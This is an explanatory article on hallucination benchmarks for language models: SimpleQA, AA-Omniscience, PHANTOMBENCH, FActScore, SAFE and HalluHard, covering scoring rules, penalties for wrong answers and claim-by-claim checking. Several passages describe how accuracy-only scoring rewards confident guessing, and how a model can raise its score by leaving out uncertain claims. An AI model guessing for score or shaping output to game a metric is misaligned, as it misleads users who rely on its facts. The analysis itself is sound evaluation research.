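|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o ranks first by F-score but last with the penalty for wrong answers. The penalty also puts Claude 3 Haiku, which answered very few questions correctly, ahead of a model that got seven times as many right. Neither score is much use without the three columns before them.

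### Repairs

A benchmark with thousands of questions can still ask nearly the same thing over and over. In SimpleQA, 119 questions ask when some Colombian municipality came into being. A Google team, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep only one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
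| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and kinds of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 |

The 809 questions removed because of publishers' settings were not necessarily bad. The most instructive repair changed how numerical answers were graded and removed no questions. SimpleQA's judge required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, which is harsh when reputable sources differ slightly. In the new version, the reference answer for the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, but the judge accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Adding such ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions.

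Haas and colleagues also had the judge grade each response ten times, and they read the responses whose grades varied most. One was an answer to how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour. The model answered 180, and the reference answer is 200. Another was a reply to a question about a Colombian footballer's full name. The model replied that it could find no such player, which might be an abstention or a false claim. Haas and colleagues revised the judge's instructions after finding these patterns.

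They deliberately made the benchmark harder by preferring to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. The original trainers had also selected questions that OpenAI's models missed. Both versions therefore leave developers room to improve, but neither gives a good estimate of how often a model is wrong about the facts people usually ask for.

### When a guess pays

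OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for models without web access. It calls the share of wrong answers the hallucination rate, and the denominator is all questions. The abstentions below are what remains, and the last two columns subtract one or three points for each wrong answer:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
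| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | +15 | −65 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | +8 | −84 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

On accuracy, o4-mini scores 2 points higher than its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although hardly anyone would prefer it as a source of facts.

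The reason is simple to derive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's best answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is positive, that is, when q(1 + L) > L. The threshold is therefore:

t = L / (1 + L)

Accuracy sets L to zero, so the threshold is also zero and even a guess that is very unlikely to be right is worth making. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as an example. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays can expect to get one right and 364 wrong, which on accuracy scores one point more than answering "I don't know" every time.

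| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

Even a tiny penalty is enough to change the order of the two small models. At L = 0.05, gpt-5-thinking-mini is already ahead of o4-mini. At about L = 2.4 it also passes gpt-5-thinking, which knows far more but answers nearly everything. (This is slightly unfair to gpt-5-thinking, since nobody had told the models about a penalty and they might have answered less often if they had known.)

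No single L is right for every use. Someone who checks every answer loses little from a wrong one and may want the model's best guess, while a pharmacist would want a high penalty.

A model can follow a threshold only if it can roughly estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each SimpleQA answer. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct, but the models consistently overstated their accuracy.

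### Why models make things up

Scoring explains why a developer might tolerate guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also try to explain where the false answers come from. They show theoretically that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, can lead to false statements even if that text contains no errors.

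The proof connects writing to an easier-looking task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements for this task are valid ones from the training text, and half are random false ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier here. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is:

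err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In this formula, err is the probability that the model writes something false, err_iiv is its error rate as a classifier ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text. Standard pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its prediction error just by rescaling its probabilities.

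The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier can accept a false statement. The model gives such a statement a probability above 1/|E|, while the test includes it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier can also reject a valid statement. The model gives all the rejected valid statements a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, however common they are in the training text. If the model is calibrated, the rejected statements, valid and false together, must have about the same total probability in the model as in the training text, so false statements must make up the difference.

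Suppose that a person's birthday never appears in the training text and that texts about such people always give a date. A classifier can't tell the true date from the false ones, so its error rate is one half. There are 364 false answers and two valid ones, the true date and "I don't know". The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99% minus δ. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is 1 because the training text never gives that answer about these people. The theorem therefore allows a model to avoid hallucinating, but one that imitates its training text faithfully will hallucinate about facts it could not have learned.

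Kalai and colleagues then estimate how many such facts there are. They use the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of examples in the training data whose question comes up exactly once with an answer. The idea goes back to Alan Turing: if many things in a sample occur only once, many others probably didn't make it into the sample at all. For N training examples, with a probability of at least 99%:

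err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest, which is 364 for birthdays. If the singleton rate is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With a million examples the lower bound falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand it no longer guarantees any errors. The paper's summary, that 20% singletons imply at least 20% hallucinations, holds only approximately and for very large N.

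The result also depends on strong assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, so that knowing one birthday doesn't help with another, and each fact must have only one wording. The training data must consist of ideal question-and-answer pairs, and the questions must come from the same distribution as those the model will face later. Kalai and colleagues call that last assumption unrealistic, though they expect real conditions to make errors more common.

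Singletons also don't explain every hallucination. Models are known for inventing references to books and articles, even though real publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models represent such facts poorly. Their extreme example is an old-fashioned program that predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the program predicts the next word from "out of" alone. It therefore can't reliably produce "her mind" for the first and "his mind" for the second, and must be wrong at least half the time.

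### Telling the model the penalty

Training after pretraining can teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores discourage abstaining. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses a judge to mark responses to real users' requests out of 10. Under its rubric, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair response with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

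Their remedy is an "open rubric", in which the prompt states how the evaluator will score wrong answers and abstentions. For example, an error might lose 3 points, or abstaining might earn 0.75 points and an error nothing. These rules are equivalent because both make answering worthwhile above 75% confidence. In general, a reward of t for abstaining is equivalent to a penalty of L = t/(1 − t) for an error.

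They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The experiment asked whether a developer who looked only at the score would want to add this consistency check. Each cell shows the score without the check and then with it:

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
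|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy, the check lowered every model's score. When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at those two penalties, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time, so they were badly overconfident.

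Stating the rule also separates what a model knows from how cautious it is. When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA in the usual way, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. When the prompt told both models to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini led 21.8% to 20.2%. Its abstentions fell from 63.2% of questions to 1.5%, but its accuracy rose only 5.8 points. About one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

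The experiment supports penalties more strongly than it supports announcing them. The check already raised all four scores in the second column, where the prompt didn't mention a penalty. Announcing the scoring rule changes whether the check helps only when there is no penalty, and in that case Kalai and colleagues used a different check. Because abstaining is pointless without a penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers. The third column therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it doesn't show that the abstaining version of the check is compatible with high accuracy.

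Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some limits. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Such a test could also measure whether a model can work out for itself how serious a mistake would be. And grading answers only as correct, wrong or abstained doesn't suit a hedged one such as "I would guess Tuesday".

The larger claim, that accuracy leaderboards keep models hallucinating, is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The experiment shows which version of a model a given score would favor, but not how much developers care about that score or whether models trained under a different one would hallucinate less. Developers can penalize wrong answers in training even if leaderboards don't. OpenAI evidently found a way to make gpt-5-thinking-mini abstain on half of SimpleQA when most benchmarks gave it no credit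 for abstaining.

### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis put a penalty for wrong answers into its main score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised the vague ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case from 2020. Models answer without tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer but doesn't say by how much, so the rubric is only partly open.

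The judge has four grades. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a response that says it isn't certain is not attempted. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the three measures are:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

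hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score uses L = 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% put its net score well below zero. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Even the model that abstained most often attempted 42% of the questions.

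Version 1.1 followed in October 2026, after models had improved a great deal. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on version 1.1, so a drop between versions doesn't mean a model got worse.

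Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong and about 9% were abstentions or partial answers. The hallucination rate is then 12 / (100 − 79), or about 57%. Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

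| Denominator | Fable 5.2's wrong answers |
|---|---|
| All questions | 12% |
| Questions it answered correctly or incorrectly | 13% |
| Questions it didn't answer correctly | 57% |

All three percentages describe the same set of answers. Someone who reads "57% hallucination rate" as meaning that most of the model's answers are false has misunderstood it badly. But the 57% does contain a useful warning. When Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it is more likely to give a wrong one than to abstain or get part of the way. (OpenAI's SimpleQA rate uses the first denominator, and some of its other rates count claims or whole responses.)

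Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, but Fable 5.2 has the three best net scores, each at a different setting. The third of these is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that if it answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, so both Gemini models must be at least 13 percentage points behind Fable 5.2 on accuracy.

Which model is better again depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose one of the Gemini models gets 60% right. It answers 4% of the other 40% wrong, which is 1.6% of all questions. At L = 1, Fable 5.2 scores higher, by 67 to about 58. The Gemini model scores higher once L exceeds about 1.8.

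Next on the list is LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with a hallucination rate of 8%. Its low rate is much less impressive. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly and got 8% of the rest wrong, its net score would be about −3. If it never answered, its net score would rise to 0 and its hallucination rate would fall to 0%. The hallucination rate is useful for comparing models with similar accuracy, and it should always be reported with accuracy.

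Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its overall Intelligence Index, but in place of the net score it gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model's score can fall slightly when it answers one more question correctly. With 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 others out of 100, Fable 5.2 scores 7.9 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points. If it correctly answered one question on which it had abstained, it would score 8.0 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00, because the same 12 errors would be a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

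Hedged answers are another weak point. The grading prompt in Jackson and colleagues' first version includes a question about who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The reference answer is Carl Ginet. A sample response says that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The prompt tells the judge to mark this as not attempted. SimpleQA counts a hedged contradiction as an error, so the same response would probably be marked incorrect there. AA-Omniscience is more lenient toward models that express doubt, but it also lets them add any number of wrong names to "I don't know" without penalty.

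### Terms that don't exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) removes the chance of a lucky guess by asking about 62,411 things that don't exist. A program takes real names apart and recombines the pieces, producing terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and events such as the "Delta Air train crash". It keeps a name only if an exact search finds no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judges whether each response abstains. The hallucination rate is the share of all responses that don't abstain.

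The wording of the question matters a great deal. These are the hallucination rates for invented terms when the prompt asks whether the term exists and when it asks what the term means:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
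| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

Most of these models can usually tell that a term is made up, but they often explain it anyway if the question assumes it exists. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama explained invented terms about twice as often as the 8-billion one. Specialized training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated less than the general model on medical terms (47% against 90%), while a legal version of Mistral hallucinated more than its general counterpart on legal terms (90% against 64%).

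A model that always abstained would get a perfect score, so Jung and Gonen also asked about real things. The models that abstained most on invented names tended to abstain more on common real ones too, which suggests that some of their success came from general caution. But abstention rates for invented names matched those for rare real names much more closely than those for common ones, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.31 across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The link to rare names is the best reason to take the benchmark seriously, because people do ask about obscure things, and reference answers for those are hard to collect in large numbers.

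The definition of hallucination is too strict in places, however. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has made a reasonable inference. A web search also suggested that 4.6% of the names in a sample were real, though removing them didn't change the findings.

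The definition is also too lenient, because a response can abstain and still contain something false. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that the judge had counted as abstentions, and 11 included invented or incorrect information. When asked about the Delta Air train crash, Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there was no well-known event of that name. It then added a false story about a 2017 train derailment near Atlanta that grounded a Delta plane.

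## FActScore to HalluHard: checking long answers claim by claim

A SimpleQA answer is a name, a number or a date, so one grade is enough for it. A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong, and a single verdict on the whole text would hide most of that. Evaluators therefore usually break a long answer into claims and check them one at a time:

1. Split the response into single claims.
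2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the text.
3. Retrieve evidence from an encyclopedia or the web.
4. Label the claim as supported or not supported.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of claims, and average the result over all responses.

### Three sentences, nine claims

Suppose a model writes this about an invented scientist:

*Marta Vellin was a Norwegian chemist born in Bergen in 1911. She studied at the University of Oslo, where she found a new way to purify vanadium. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1952.*

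A reliable encyclopedia agrees that Vellin was a Norwegian chemist from Bergen who studied in Oslo and found the vanadium method. But it gives 1913 as the year of birth, places the discovery at a steelworks in Trondheim, and lists no Nobel Prize. A fine split produces nine claims:

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Marta Vellin was Norwegian | Yes |
| Marta Vellin was a chemist | Yes |
| Marta Vellin was born in Bergen | Yes |
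| Marta Vellin was born in 1911 | No |
| Marta Vellin studied at the University of Oslo | Yes |
| Marta Vellin found a new way to purify vanadium | Yes |
| Marta Vellin found it at the University of Oslo | No |
| Marta Vellin won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | No |
| Marta Vellin won that prize in 1952 | No |

The score is 5/9, or 56%. A coarser split might produce five claims: "Norwegian chemist", "born in Bergen in 1911", "studied at the University of Oslo", "found a new way to purify vanadium there" and "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1952". Only two of those are fully supported, so the score would fall to 40%. If each sentence counted as one claim, the score would be zero, because every sentence contains a mistake.

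None of these splits is wrong, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same splitting procedure. The imaginary Nobel Prize also lowers the average by the same amount as a birth date that is two years off.

### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this procedure into a widely used measure. They call the single claims atomic facts. Whole sentences were too coarse for them: a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. For a response y, the score is:

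f(y) = supported facts in y / all facts in y

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Refusals drop out.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, restates the measure's three assumptions: that there can be no reasonable dispute about whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as the source because together they come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

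FActScore sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages and gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, split each biography into individual facts, and paid annotators corrected the split. Other annotators then checked the facts against Wikipedia. The total cost was about $4 per biography. On the tenth of the data that two people labeled, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system.

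| System | Prompts answered | Facts per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. All three systems also made more mistakes toward the end of a biography, so a test of short answers may miss some of the errors in long ones.

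PerplexityAI's 71.5% is surprisingly low for a system that could have copied the right Wikipedia page. Part of the explanation is that the score's denominator includes facts labelled "irrelevant". Annotators used this third label for facts that had nothing to do with the person or that depended on an earlier false one (such as the year of Vellin's imaginary prize). The published scores match the published label shares only if irrelevant facts count as failures. Excluding them, PerplexityAI would score about 85%, ChatGPT 65% and InstructGPT 49%.

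Because human checking is expensive, Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each fact is true or false. Retrieval brings the automatic score much closer to the human one. With ChatGPT as the judge, InstructGPT scored 82.1% without the passages, almost double the human figure, and 47.6% with them.

The paper's summary reports an error of less than 2% for the automatic version. This is the gap between a system's overall estimated score and its human score, so wrong "supported" labels can cancel out wrong "not supported" ones. The low error also depends on choosing the right variant for each system. The variant that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. The two best variants still ranked the three systems correctly, and their scores for a larger group of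 13 (twelve models and human-written biographies) correlated with each other at 0.99.

### LongFact, SAFE and a reward for saying more

In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues moved beyond biographies and checked claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia, whose coverage is limited. GPT-4 wrote the 2,280 questions in their prompt set, LongFact, which span 38 topics. Some ask about specific objects, such as a place or an event, and others about broad concepts.

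Their checker is called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). As *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a language model extracts self-contained claims. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the short excerpts that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

Wei, Yang and colleagues tested SAFE on about 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies, and its labels matched the human ones on 72% of them. They then checked 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. The original annotators could use only Wikipedia, whereas SAFE could search the whole web, so some of the disagreements probably came from the difference in sources rather than from anyone's judgment.

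The other contribution was a score that takes length into account. FActScore measures precision alone, so a model can do very well by writing "Marta Vellin was a chemist" and stopping. Recall is hard to define for an open-ended question, because nobody has a list of everything a good answer should contain. F1@K gets around this by choosing a number K of supported facts that a reader would want. With S supported facts and N unsupported ones:

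precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of this precision and recall, like the spam filter's F1, and it is zero if S is zero. At K = 64, the one-fact answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/64, so its F1@64 is 0.03. An answer with 50 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones gets 0.81.

The difference matters for real models too. In Min and colleagues' larger comparison, the small open models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca averaged 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46. Putting those averages into the formula gives an F1@64 of roughly 0.17 for Alpaca and 0.33 for Vicuna.

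The choice of K reflects a judgment about how much people want to read. It should be low for someone who wants a two-line answer, and lowering it can reverse a ranking of models. Once a response has K supported facts, additional ones don't increase recall. Splitting a response into finer claims also raises S, the number of supported facts, so F1@K is even more sensitive to the splitting step than precision is.

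### Where the steps go wrong

Splitting an answer into claims is the easiest step to check, and the available evidence suggests it isn't the weakest. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract claims from ten answers to research questions. The automatic extractor found 128 claims, including all those the students found and three valid ones both had missed. Only one of the 128 shouldn't have been extracted. The study is small, and it covers claims attached to citations, which are easier to spot than claims in ordinary prose.

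Taking a claim out of context can make it look false, most clearly in computer code. A response may define a function in one line and call it in the next, and a fact-checker given only the call will search the web for the function and conclude that it doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues therefore have the judge read each code response in full.

Vague and subjective claims break the assumption that no one would dispute whether a claim is supported. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that five were subjective. One was a prediction that an actor's achievements would prove "as heroic as those of the characters he portrayed". PerplexityAI had copied a journalist's tribute from Wikipedia and presented it as fact. It is hard to say what evidence could support or refute such a prediction.

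Missing evidence is a harder problem, because it can mean that the claim is false or that the checker looked in the wrong place. Seven of the 30 facts were marked as unsupported after the whole page was read, often because the page didn't mention something it should have. One claim was that the silent-film actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). Her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her, which is decent evidence against the claim. In another case, Zamfir Arbore's page didn't mention his work for the newspaper *Românul*, but the newspaper's page did, so the annotator's label was wrong.

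Even if every label is right, the average can give a poor picture of the answer. One biography of Mary I of England in the FActScore paper is accurate but leaves out the central event. It describes how she lost her place in the succession and how her half-brother became king, but not how she regained her place and came to the throne.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing the facts in advance. Its prompt asks for an overview of about 200 words that must include three particular details, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. An omitted detail counts as wrong, and a refusal earns one point out of three. The results for individual details agreed with human judgment 88% of the time. The drawback is that this detailed check ignores everything else in the overview. A cruder filter compares the response with the subject's Wikipedia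 description, mostly by similarity of meaning, and it agreed with human judgment 79% of the time.

True claims can also mislead in combination. Suppose 60% of patients recovered on a drug, 60% recovered on a placebo, and 40 countries have approved the drug. An answer that omits the placebo result but gives the other two facts would score 100%, although most readers would conclude that the drug works. F1@K doesn't help, because it counts supported facts without checking which ones are missing. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit nuanced human writing that contains "intentional or implicit deception". The warning seems just as relevant to models that write persuasively.

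### GPT-5 on the same prompts

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the prompts from both benchmarks but used its own checking procedure. First, o3 lists the factual claims in a response that are relevant to the prompt. A program groups them into batches of ten. Another instance of o3 gets each batch, along with the original prompt and the full response, and uses a browser to mark every claim as true, false or unsure.

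Checking claims in batches saves work, since a response with 40 claims needs four checking sessions instead of 40. Including the full response makes the rewriting step less important, because the checker can tell who "she" refers to. A checker with a browser can also open web pages, while SAFE uses only the excerpts in the search results.

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports the share of claims with errors, both when the tested models could browse and when they couldn't. In both settings, gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on the three sets of prompts. The smaller GPT-5 models also had significantly lower rates than the previous generation. (OpenAI used a different grader for real ChatGPT conversations.)

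Here o3 graded its own answers against those of its successor, GPT-5. Favoring its own answers would have narrowed GPT-5's lead, so self-preference is unlikely to explain the result. But a model can improve its claim-level error rate, like its FActScore, by leaving out claims it is less sure of.

Fan and colleagues put the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on LongFact at around 1%, even without browsing. With so few errors, the prompts can hardly distinguish between strong models.

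### HalluHard

Without web search, gpt-5-thinking has a hallucination rate of 64.8% on the benchmark that Fan and colleagues built in response. The earlier test used the same model but differed in nearly every other way.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions in four fields:

| Field | Questions | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 250 | An existing set of legal questions, plus 50 based on California bar exams |
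| Research | 250 | Abstracts of papers up to 2023, half with over 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30 |
| Medicine | 250 | Published guidelines from before 2023 |
| Programming | 200 | Requests for code in Python, R, Scala and Elixir |

GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions, and experts in each field reviewed the full set. One legal question asks whether a witness may testify that the night before an alleged assault, the accused man said he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A programming question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of synchronizing computers.

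Each conversation has three turns. The tested model answers an opening question and then two natural follow-ups, each written by a second model that plays the user and reads the conversation so far. The tested model also sees the whole conversation each time, and every question comes with an instruction to cite a source inline for each factual claim.

To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations per field in law, research and medicine, and sampled five claims from each response, for up to 1,500 claims per model and field. Sampling a fixed number keeps very long answers from dominating the total. They argue that it also stops models from scoring better by making few claims, but a model that makes five safe claims would still score better than one that makes five safe claims and twenty risky ones.

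For programming, they ran all 200 conversations and counted a response as hallucinated if it contained at least one invented package, installation command, function or argument. One example is importing "dataframe" from the NumPy library, which doesn't contain it. The headline average therefore combines three rates measured per claim with one measured per response.

### A judge that opens the sources

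In the other three fields, the judge checks claims that come with a citation, and it looks for the cited work rather than any evidence. GPT-5-mini plans up to five rounds of searching and stops early if it has enough. In each round it can open about two web pages and one PDF. A program then selects the most relevant passages, up to roughly 1,500 words, and the judge decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination. If the judge can't decide, a model that can search the web by itself takes over.

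Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model cites the SimpleQA paper, which exists, but writes that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper actually requires answers that do not change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the cited paper exists would have passed this claim.

The two students labeled the claims they had both extracted, about 120 in all, and settled on a consensus. The work took around ten hours, because they had to read and understand the papers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with them:

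| Comparison | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The HalluHard judge did best on support, at about a third of the cost of the OpenAI model. But it beat SAFE by only about seven claims, all from ten responses in one field. A separate check of 100 legal claims found similar agreement, 94% and 86%.

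When SAFE misjudged whether a source supported a claim and the new judge got it right, the cause was missing text about half the time. In one case, a model correctly cited a physics review for a statement about how certain hypothetical particles affect a rare decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the search excerpts showed only that the paper was a general review.

The new judge also makes mistakes, mostly by being too strict. It rejected a real article because the citation gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. It also rejected an accurate summary of a book on how students learn because the model had added sample physics class questions that aren't in the book. On other claims it was too lenient. The students also disagreed about how strict to be, with one wanting the source's own terms and the other accepting a paraphrase.

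HalluHard's hallucination rate also counts true statements that give a wrong page number or go slightly beyond their source, and it excludes uncited claims, so it is not the share of claims that are false. These rules probably explain a good part of the gap between 1% on LongFact and 65% on HalluHard, though HalluHard's obscure subject matter surely contributes.

### With and without web search

These are the rates for some of the models, in percent:

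| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |

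The newest models in the study date from December 2025, so the hallucination rates are out of date and less interesting than how the effect of web search varied by subject. Web search halved Opus's average rate, with nearly all of the improvement in research and medicine. It did not change GPT-5.2's rate in law, and it slightly raised Opus's rate in programming.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the source itself was wrong. Subtracting that from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

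| Model | Source wrong or nonexistent | Real source, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

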